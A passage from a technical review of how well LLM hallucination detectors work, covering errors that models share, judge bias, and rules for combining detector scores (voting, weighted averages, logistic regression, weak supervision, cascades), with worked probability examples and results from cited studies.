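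That mix changes as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many errors that repeated across samples. So a consistency detector that works well on a small model may miss a greater share of a large model's errors. DECK's results fit this pattern. On TriviaQA, the best detector in each family had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o.

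A stricter agreement threshold may not solve the problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark 50 times each. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had an error rate of 28% when told to reason step by step. These rates may not apply to newer systems because GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. Four-option questions also produce more agreement by chance than open ones.

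Rewording the question can expose some errors that resampling does not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting could make a model answer correctly. If at least one did, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. DECK uses "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for errors that change from sample to sample. *HACK* (2025) similarly found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly.

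Kim, Gal and colleagues applied 14 recent hallucination methods to two models. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than answers that openly expressed uncertainty. A benchmark that counts both as hallucinations can therefore make a detector look more useful than it is, because a reader can already see that "I'm not sure, but maybe 1826" needs checking. For errors that no rewording corrected, signals from inside the model worked better than signals from its output.

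### Questions with no answer

In the hardest case in DECK, the model confidently gives the same answer every time to a question that nobody can answer. The consistency detector finds agreement, the token-probability detector finds high probabilities, and the judge can't answer the question either. DECK calls this a universal blind spot of detectors that rely on a model's output.

The study tested this with 500 SelfAware questions. It counted answers that admitted uncertainty as sound and all others as hallucinations. By this measure, GPT-4o hallucinated on 91% of the questions. Of the 15 scores for GPT-4o, 13 had an AUROC below 0.5, which means the detector usually gave a higher risk score to an honest "I don't know" than to a fabrication. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge did best, at 0.53, and self-evaluation did worst, at 0.33, down from 0.68 on TriviaQA.

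Combining the detectors' scores did not help. DECK compared the best judge alone, that judge with one other detector, and a weighted average of the three best detectors. Across all three models, the AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61. A combination needs at least one detector that can separate fabrications from sound answers, and none of these could do so reliably.

The evidence in DECK does not establish its conclusion that detectors of this kind must fail on such questions. A judge can recognize that a question has no answer without knowing the subject, and a stronger judge, or a prompt that asks directly whether the question has an answer, might do better. A program labeled the answers by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", so it could count a sensible reply like "historians still disagree about this" as a fabrication. Only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 answers were labeled sound, so the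 AUROC for most detectors is uncertain by about 0.05 to 0.08.

The study also gives only weak evidence that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash repeated themselves. It measured their consistency with an exact-match score that was zero for every answer, and the threshold then put all the answers in the high-consistency half, whether or not the model had repeated itself. Only the Llama-3-8B result, with 62% of answers both consistent and confident, directly supports the explanation.

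DECK proposes identifying such questions before scoring, then either refusing to answer them or retrieving evidence. This would avoid relying on scores that don't work, but it requires a reliable way to recognize the questions, which the study did not build or test.

The model's internal activations may offer a signal. DECK trained simple probes on Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers and applied them to SelfAware. A probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.43, while probes on layers 8 and 24 of the model's 32 reached 0.63 and 0.61. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was still distinguishable from guessing, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. That is too weak for practical use, but it suggests that the activations contain some information that the model's output doesn't show.

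### When the source is wrong

Faithfulness detectors, which DECK did not test, check whether a source supports the answer but not whether the source is correct, complete or relevant.

Suppose a hospital lowers the recommended dose of a drug but leaves the old guideline in its search index. A model retrieves it and repeats the old dose. The entailment model might give this claim a probability of 0.98, for a risk score of 0.02. The Lexis+ AI answer about abortion law was an error of this type, because it followed a genuine but outdated description of the law.

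The source can also be accurate but answer a different question. If a parent asks about a child's dose and the search returns the adult page, the claim "the dose is 500 mg" matches the page. A developer can make this error easier to catch by having the program write out each claim in full, as in "the dose for a six-year-old is 500 mg", which the adult page doesn't support.

When a source is incomplete, a detector that checks answers against it can pass dangerous answers and flag true ones. If a patient's medication list omits a blood thinner, a model may correctly report that nothing on the list interacts with ibuprofen, and the detector will pass this dangerous answer. If the model instead adds a true warning that ibuprofen can cause bleeding, the detector may flag the warning as unsupported, and blocking it would make the answer less safe.

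Other detectors are also unlikely to catch an error that the model copied from a bad source document. Repeated answers will tend to agree because the model reads the same document each time, and copying usually produces high token probabilities, so neither signal is likely to flag the error. A judge that compares the answer with the document will approve the answer, and a detector that searches the same index the model used may find the same bad page. A judge that relies on its own knowledge could notice an outdated dose, but it could also reject a correct dose that changed after its training. It is safer to check the source before the model answers, including its date, the patient or jurisdiction it covers, and whether it addresses the question.

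### Mistakes that different models share

Detecting entrenched errors requires a judge that does not share the answering model's mistakes. Several recent studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

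Models can agree on a wrong answer more often in specialized fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Different models can also invent the same names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the modules invented in code for the programming language Rust appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of other hallucinations in the code.

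Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues used open questions and included those that the larger model answered correctly. Their figure is more useful to a developer choosing a judge, and it suggests that a strong model from another company could catch many Entrenched errors. But it comes from a single pair of models, and a judge can also approve a false answer that it would not have produced itself.

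In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models assess the same true and false claims, using 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models typically accepted were false.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe reading the models' verdicts, that share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, although the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

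Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one text entails another, the task faithfulness detectors perform. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member on three datasets.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
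|---|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items, since the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. But models also voted for wrong answers in the Colombian law study, where the questions had fixed answers. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

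Different types of judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a specialized decision model. The decision model made 84 confident errors, and 73 of them also appeared in the median verdict of three language models.

Newer models also share failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so looking only at pairs may lead a developer to underestimate how often a whole panel fails. Seventeen problems is a small number, though, and some could have faulty reference answers. On science questions with free-text answers, the shared failure rate was 12.7%.

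These studies suggest that an extra vote on a panel does not necessarily add new evidence, and that even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. For high-stakes use, one accurate judge may be better than a large panel that includes weaker judges.

A judge related to the answering model may also be more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine judge models to mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

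This bias causes a hallucination detector to miss errors. When Llama-3-8B judged its own TriviaQA answers in DECK, its AUROC was 0.67, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reached 0.84 on the same answers. Those two judges are far more capable, so their advantage may not come only from judging another model's answers. But on GPT-4o's PopQA answers, the much weaker Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o itself. A developer should therefore test candidate judges on labelled answers from the model they will check, and count how many of that model's hallucinations each judge approves.

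## Rules for combining detector scores

The simplest combining rules use only each detector's yes-or-no flag. Others combine the scores and then apply a single threshold, which keeps more information, but the developer usually needs labelled answers to set the weights.

### Flagging when either or both detectors fire

Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and 5% of answers contain a hallucination. Of 20,000 answers, 1,000 contain a hallucination and 19,000 are sound. One detector alone flags 800 of the answers with hallucinations and 1,900 of the sound answers, so its precision is 800 / 2,700, or about 0.30.

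If the system flags an answer when either detector fires, it misses a hallucination only when both detectors miss it. With independent errors, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so recall rises to 0.96. Both detectors leave a sound answer unflagged 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the false-alarm rate rises to 0.19 and precision falls to 0.21. If the system requires both detectors to fire, recall is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and precision is 0.77.

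"Independent" here means independent within each class. Among hallucinations, one detector firing must not change the chance that the other fires, and the same must hold among sound answers. Medical researchers often make this assumption about diagnostic tests. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they do so because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other.

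A correction for dependence follows from the definition of correlation. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two detectors' recalls. The covariance of the two flags among hallucinations is P(both fire) − r₁r₂, and the standard deviation of a flag with probability r is √(r(1 − r)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so

P(both fire) = r₁r₂ + ρ √(r₁(1 − r₁) r₂(1 − r₂))

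P(either fires) = r₁ + r₂ − P(both fire)

The same formulas give the false-alarm rates if r₁ and r₂ are the detectors' false-alarm rates and ρ is the correlation among sound answers. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, uses equivalent formulas with the covariance written out.

With a correlation of 0.5 in each class, requiring both detectors gives a recall of 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Precision drops from 0.77 to 0.41. The table shows all the cases. Its last column estimates the recall a developer would get by moving the threshold of one detector to reach the same false-alarm rate, assuming that detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each class.

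| Rule | Correlation | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Recall of one detector at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector | – | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Either fires | 0 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Both fire | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Either fires | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.145 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Both fire | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.055 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, adding the second detector raises recall by 7 points when either detector can flag an output and by 22 points when both must flag it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is about 2 points under each rule, and a developer could get nearly the same result by adjusting the first detector's threshold.

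Correlation between detectors has different effects on hallucinations and on sound answers. When both detectors must fire, correlation hurts mainly through shared false alarms. If the two detectors in the example were correlated only on hallucinations, requiring both would give a recall of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. When either detector is enough to flag an answer, shared misses hurt, but shared false alarms help because the second detector adds fewer new ones. A developer should therefore count agreements separately for hallucinations and for sound answers.

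Correlations of this size occur in practice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests were independent, adding the second would raise recall from 0.90 to 0.99 and the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.19. But the second test also missed the tenth cancer, so recall stayed at 0.90, while the false-alarm rate rose to 0.14. The correlation was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the others. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer who runs the same judge twice should expect a similar result.

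Correlation can also be negative. A PCR test detects a current coronavirus infection, while an antibody test may turn positive only weeks later, when the virus has gone. A consistency detector and a judge could complement each other in the same way if the judge catches mostly errors that the model repeats. Two detectors that each have a recall of 0.80 can't have a correlation below −0.25 among hallucinations, and at that value they never miss the same hallucination.

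### Majority votes

With three detectors, the system can flag an answer when at least two fire. If each detector fires with probability p, independently of the others, all three fire with probability p³ and exactly two fire with probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

P(majority fires) = 3p² − 2p³

For detectors like those in the example, recall is 0.896 and the false-alarm rate is 0.028, both better than for a single detector. Precision is 0.63.

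Pairwise correlations are not enough to extend this formula to correlated errors, because the result also depends on how often all three detectors fire together. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5 among hallucinations, the majority's recall can be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. Recall is lowest when the third detector always catches the hallucinations that any two catch.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gets a single answer by assuming that each case has its own probability that a voter is right, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the voters are independent once that probability is fixed. For the three detectors with a correlation of 0.5, this model gives a recall of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.088, which is only slightly better than using one detector and costs three times as much.

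The paper also compared trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on the same stocks and dates. A majority vote among independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, because the correlation between the models was 0.96.

For larger panels, Kohli's estimate that nine judges were worth about two independent ones comes from a formula in survey statistics:

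effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the k correlated votes. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes. Five judges would already provide 2.0, and no number of judges with this correlation could exceed 1 / 0.39, or 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Halving the correlation to 0.20 would give the nine judges about 3.5 effective votes, a bigger gain than adding any number of similar judges.

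### Putting scores on a common scale

Yes-or-no rules discard information. An answer that falls just short of both detectors' thresholds is more suspicious than one with two scores near zero, but the rules flag neither. To use this difference, a developer has to combine the scores themselves, which are on different scales. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, semantic entropy depends on the number of samples, and cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, runs from −1 to 1.

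Bouchard and Chauhan convert cosine similarity to their scale of 0 to 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2. But scores with the same range can still mean different things. Answers to the same question rarely have a negative cosine similarity, so the converted score rarely falls below 0.5, while a judge's score is often exactly 0. The judge would therefore have far more influence on the ranking in an unweighted average.

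A better method is to convert each score to an estimated probability of hallucination. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to labelled answers. A developer can also replace each score with its rank among past answers, which needs no labels, or with a p-value, which allows a statistical guarantee on false alarms.

### Weighted averages

Bouchard and Chauhan's ensemble is a weighted average of K confidence scores:

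confidence = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The Python toolkit uqlm combines detector scores in a weighted average, with weights that are zero or positive and sum to 1. It tunes the weights on labelled answers. It can first choose the weights that maximize a measure such as AUROC and then choose a threshold, or it can choose the weights and threshold together to maximize a measure such as F1. Weights tuned for AUROC remain usable if the developer later changes the threshold. Joint tuning optimizes performance at a single threshold, but F1 changes abruptly whenever an answer crosses that threshold, so with few labels the result can depend on a handful of answers.

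CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, a tutorial for the toolkit, tunes an ensemble on GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100 arithmetic problems from SVAMP and tests it on 100 more. The program gave a weight of 0.83 to the average probability that repeated answers do not contradict the original, 0.12 to GPT-4o-mini's judgment of its own answer, 0.04 to token probability and almost nothing to exact matches between answers. It set the threshold at 0.74 and accepted answers that scored above it.

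These weights prevent the judge from flagging an answer by itself. If the repeated answers agree and the token probabilities are high, a verdict of "Incorrect" lowers the confidence only from 1 to 0.88, still well above the threshold. That may be sensible for this judge, which rejected three of the first five tuning answers although all five were right. But the weights also let through every wrong answer that the model repeats confidently, and only a judge can catch those errors. A developer who trusts the judge could add a rule that flags every answer it marks "Incorrect".

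The tutorial reports a precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.978, with correct answers as the positive class. Since 89 of the 100 test answers were correct, these figures imply that the ensemble accepted 87 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and rejected 2 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. It therefore caught 5 of the 11 wrong answers, a hallucination recall of 45%, although 11 wrong answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

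The choice of positive class also affects tuning. The toolkit offers the F-beta score, a version of F1 in which a beta above 1 gives recall more weight. If correct answers are again the positive class, a beta above 1 favors accepting correct answers, so a developer who mainly fears missed hallucinations is better served by a beta below 1.

Without labels, uqlm uses the fixed weights of BSDetector, an earlier method by Chen and Mueller: 0.56 for non-contradiction, 0.14 for exact matches and 0.30 for the model's judgment of its own answer. These weights give the model's judgment more influence, but the developer still needs labelled answers to choose a threshold.

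### Trained combiners

Logistic regression also adds up weighted scores, but converts the sum to a probability:

ln(risk / (1 − risk)) = b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b_K s_K

The weights can be negative, so the method can correct a detector that scores correct answers higher than hallucinations, which a weighted average can't do. It can also reduce the weight of detectors that rely on the same evidence. In the two-detector example, the odds of a hallucination before any check are 1 to 19. A flag from one detector multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. If the detectors' errors are independent, a flag from the second multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 19, which is a probability of 0.77. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second flag multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, and the probability is 0.41.

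A decision tree can learn that one score matters only when another is high, which logistic regression can't do unless the developer adds a term for it. For example, a tree could learn to flag an answer if the repeated answers agree but the judge rejects it, and otherwise to rely on consistency. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the labelled answers and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

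Chauhan and colleagues compared these methods with the weighted average. Random forests had the highest AUROC in several settings. On a set of hard math problems, they reached 0.90, while the weighted average leveled off between 0.80 and 0.86. Logistic regression was competitive throughout, and Chauhan and colleagues recommend it as the best balance of accuracy and stability. Bouchard and Chauhan had earlier found that logistic regression did worse than most of the single detectors it combined. They mention this only in a footnote and don't explain it, so a developer should compare any combiner with its individual detectors on answers not used to train it.

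| Method | Labelled answers before accuracy leveled off | Main risk of overfitting |
|---|---:|---|
| Weighted average | 100–200 | Joint tuning fits the threshold to a few borderline answers |
| Logistic regression | 100–300 | Weights on similar scores become unstable; a penalty on large weights limits this |
| Random forest | 300–500 | Trees learn rules from a few unusual answers; averaging limits this |
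| Gradient boosting | 300–500 | Later trees fit noise or labelling errors |

The label counts come from Chauhan and colleagues' experiments with short answers. Boosting sometimes performed worse with more training data. On a set of questions about rivers, boosting's AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.674 to 0.663 when the share of questions used for training rose from 20% to 70%.

These numbers can mislead where hallucinations are rare. At a prevalence of 5%, 200 labelled answers contain about 10 hallucinations, too few to set the weights of six or more detectors. To get 100, a developer would have to label about 2,000 answers. Labelling extra answers that a detector flags would reduce the work, but the developer must then correct the estimated probabilities, because the sample contains a higher proportion of hallucinations than real use does. Labels from a similar task can also help. Chauhan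 and colleagues found that combiners trained on one dataset lost at most 0.03 AUROC on another from the same domain, but they did not test transfer between domains or models.

### Learning weights without correct labels

Weak supervision estimates how accurate each detector is from how often the detectors agree. Suppose three detectors vote +1 for a hallucination and −1 for a sound answer. Each is equally accurate on both classes, and their errors are independent. Let aᵢ be twice detector i's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. The average product of two detectors' votes, E₁₂ for the first two, then equals a₁a₂. It is also twice their agreement rate minus 1, which the developer can measure without labels. Three such equations give

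a₁ = √(E₁₂E₁₃ / E₂₃)

Suppose detectors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which means detector 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for detector 2 and 70% for detector 3.

The method fails if the errors are correlated, because it treats all agreement as evidence that the detectors are right, even when they share a mistake. Suppose the accuracies stay the same, but detectors 2 and 3 share enough mistakes to agree on 80% of answers (a correlation of about 0.5). The formula now estimates accuracies of 97% for detector 2, 82% for detector 3 and only 75% for detector 1, which is actually the best.

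Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, used weak supervision to detect errors in summaries. They gave GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 several prompts, each with different instructions for checking a summary against its source, and recorded each verdict as a yes or no. They then compared 16 ways of combining three, five or nine verdicts, including majority votes, logistic regression, decision trees and two weak-supervision methods, the Dawid-Skene model (1979) and LabelModel from the Snorkel toolkit. For each test dataset, they trained the combiners on the other three datasets, so they used no labels from the test dataset.

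The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound summaries that pass, for five GPT-4-Turbo prompts.

| Dataset | Best single prompt | Majority vote | Logistic regression | LabelModel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-XSUM | 69.1% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| HaluEval summaries | 72.7% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| TofuEval, interviews | 66.6% | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
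| TofuEval, meetings | 73.2% | 73.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |

LabelModel beat the majority vote on all four datasets and logistic regression on three, which suggests that weights learned from agreement can transfer better than weights learned from another dataset's labels. But LabelModel clearly beat the best single prompt only on the meeting summaries, where the margin of error is about 5 points. The best prompt also differed between datasets, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use.

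DEEP still used labels from the other datasets to select prompts and calibrate the scores. With five prompts on AggreFact-XSUM, Platt scaling reduced LabelModel's calibration error from 24% to 5%. The initial error was probably high because all five prompts used the same model, so LabelModel counted repeated mistakes as independent confirmation and became too confident.

Later results confirm that weak supervision can't make up for shared errors. Kohli applied Dawid-Skene to the panel of nine judges. It was less accurate than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%). In Kohli's simulation, judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors reached 94.0% and 96.3%. Even weighting the judges using the correct labels closed almost none of this gap.

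Recent work uses weak supervision on more varied evidence. *SALUS* (2026) looks for wrong reference queries in benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. Its label model combines heuristics and the output of several AI agents. Signals from different categories had an average correlation of only 0.08, and removing one category lowered F1 by up to 0.04. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) combines three signals to label training answers and then trains a probe on the model's activations. Once in use, the system runs only the probe instead of three detectors on every answer. However, the labelling still requires some correct reference answers.

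### Cascades

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every answer and a more compute-intensive one only where needed. If the second detector checks only the answers that the first one flagged, the cascade flags the same answers as a rule that requires both detectors to agree. In the example of 20,000 answers, the second detector would check only 2,700, but it couldn't catch hallucinations that the first one missed. To match the rule that flags an answer when either detector does, it would have to check the 17,300 unflagged answers, which saves little compute.

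A third design sends only uncertain cases to the second detector. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a medical version called "believe the extreme", in which patients take a second test only if the first is inconclusive. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) develops a cascade of this kind for detecting hallucinations.

Xue and colleagues began by asking how much consistency detectors could still improve. For each question, they sampled ten answers and used an entailment model to compare every pair. Semantic entropy and similar methods each reduce the resulting table of 100 numbers to a single score. To find the best possible use of the table, they trained a neural network on labelled examples. For three models and two question sets, the best existing method came very close to the network's AUROC. This is strong evidence that new formulas for the same table would add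 little, though a different network or more training data might give better results.

They then added a second model, the verifier, which also answered each question ten times. The cross-model score is 1 minus the average entailment between the two models' answers. In the earlier example of the hottest planet, a model that always answers Mercury is perfectly consistent with itself, but a verifier that always answers Venus would give a cross-model score near 1. A weighted average of the two scores,

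risk = (1 − λ) × disagreement with itself + λ × disagreement with the verifier,

came close to the best result that a trained network could get from both tables. Even a weaker verifier improved detection for Llama-3-70B on TriviaQA.

Running a large verifier on every question is expensive. If the original model has 7 billion parameters and the verifier has 70 billion, the extra computation is about ten times that of the consistency check. The cascade reduces this with three thresholds:

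1. If the model's disagreement with itself is below t₁, the system accepts the answer.
2. If it is above a higher threshold, t*, the system flags the answer.
3. Otherwise, the verifier answers the question ten times, and the system flags the answer if the cross-model disagreement is at least t₂.

The developer chooses what share of questions may go to the verifier, and this determines the distance between t₁ and t*.

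Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on three question sets and used GPT-4 to label the answers. The table shows results with Llama-3-70B as the verifier. It lists the largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency alone and the share of questions that had to go to the verifier to keep most of that gain.

| Question set | Largest AUROC gain | Calls for 70% of the gain | Calls for 90% | Calls for 95% |
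|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65% | 72% |

The second model clearly helps, but the cascade saves less computation than the paper's description of "very low computational cost" suggests. Keeping 95% of the gain avoids only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls. With a verifier ten times the size of the original model, the extra computation would be seven to nine times that of the consistency check. A verifier that needs less computation may save more. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, gave the best results when little computation was allowed. When the verifier was weaker than the original model, sending it only some of the questions gave the highest AUROC.

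Xue and colleagues set the thresholds on 400 questions and tested them on 400 others from the same dataset, where the thresholds performed almost as well as ones set on the test questions themselves. They also prove a bound on how much performance can be lost this way, but it is too loose to be useful at this scale. With 100 candidate values for each of two thresholds and 100 hallucinations in the validation set, the bound is a drop of 0.6 in AUROC.

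In high-stakes use, the first step of the cascade is risky because it accepts consistent answers without consulting the verifier. If a model always answers Mercury, its answers show almost no disagreement, so the system accepts an error that the verifier would have caught. An operator worried about confident, repeated errors should set t₁ so low that even consistent answers go to the verifier. Only answers inconsistent enough to flag immediately would then skip it. Where most answers are consistent, this saves very few verifier calls, and running both checks on every answer is simpler.

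## Whether combined detectors beat the best single one

A combination takes more computation than any one of its detectors and usually needs labelled answers, so it is only worth using if it beats the best of them. "The best single detector" can mean the one that scored highest on the test answers, which nobody could have known beforehand, or the one a developer would have chosen without seeing those scores. Published gains are larger when the comparison is with the developer's choice, and small when it is with the top scorer.

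### Closed-book answers

In a later version of their study, Bouchard and Chauhan tested their weighted average on answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two of math word problems, two of multiple-choice questions and two of open factual questions. Each model also produced 15 extra answers per question for the consistency detectors. Three judges, including GPT-4o, rated each answer from 0 to 100. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned the weights on four fifths of the answers and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every answer had been in a test set.

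The weighted average had a higher AUROC than all of its components in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and a higher F1 in 16. How often it won depended on which type of detector it had to beat:

| Type of the best single detector | Cases | Cases where the weighted average had the higher AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consistency | 11 | 9 |
| Judge | 8 | 7 |
| Token probability | 5 | 2 |

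In principle, a weighted average of detectors can always match the best single detector by giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. It does worse when the weights that worked best on the labelled answers are slightly wrong for new ones.

Two of the three losses to token probability involved Gemini 1.5 Flash, which hardly varied its answers. Its repeated answers were almost always identical on AI2-ARC, a set of science questions, and matched 99% of the time on the multiple-choice set CSQA. The consistency detectors had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.56 on these two sets. The weighted average still reached 0.79 on CSQA because it also used other signals. A developer who had chosen a consistency detector because it worked well with another model would have had a detector that performed near chance. Protection against such a failure may be worth more than the average gain from combining detectors.

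Bouchard and Chauhan's tables give a value only for the winner in each case, so readers can learn little about the margins from the number of wins. Bouchard and Chauhan also treat correct answers as the positive class when they calculate precision and recall. For GPT-3.5 on PopQA, the weighted average had the best F1, with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.79. It therefore accepted 79% of the correct answers, but about two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong.

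Chauhan and colleagues give fuller results for the newer models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their nine datasets cover math, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming, and paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. They merged the two programming datasets, which left 32 pairs of model and task. In 30 of these, the best combination of detectors had a higher AUROC than the best single detector.

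The margins were small. On the five short-answer sets, the best combination beat the best single detector by 0.03 on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.066. In programming, the gain was 0.01 or 0.02 for every model. In the long-form tests, which score individual claims, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.04, and the best combinations reached AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.74. At 0.74, a randomly chosen false claim gets a lower risk score than a randomly chosen true one about a quarter of the time.

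Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single detector by its performance on the test answers, which they point out makes the ensemble's gain look smaller than it would be in practice. But they also chose the best of four combining methods in hindsight in each case, which makes the gain look larger. Using logistic regression in every case removes this second effect. In their rounded results, the ensemble then has a higher AUROC than the best single detector in 25 of the 32 cases, the same in five and a lower one in two. The average gain falls to just under 0.02.

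A developer who can't see the test results in advance gains more from combining detectors. The best all-round detector on the short-answer sets was a consistency score based on entailment, with an average AUROC of 0.75 across the four models. Picking the best detector for each case with hindsight raises the average to 0.79, and combining detectors with logistic regression raises it to 0.81. Most of the improvement over a single fixed detector comes from adapting to the model and the kind of question. Labelled answers would also let a developer pick a suitable single detector, but Chauhan and colleagues note that training a combiner on the same labels takes almost no extra effort.

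The gain also depends on which scores are available. The table averages the study's results over the 20 short-answer cases.

| Available scores | Best single detector | Best combination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Scores that need only the model's text | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All scores | 0.79 | 0.82 |

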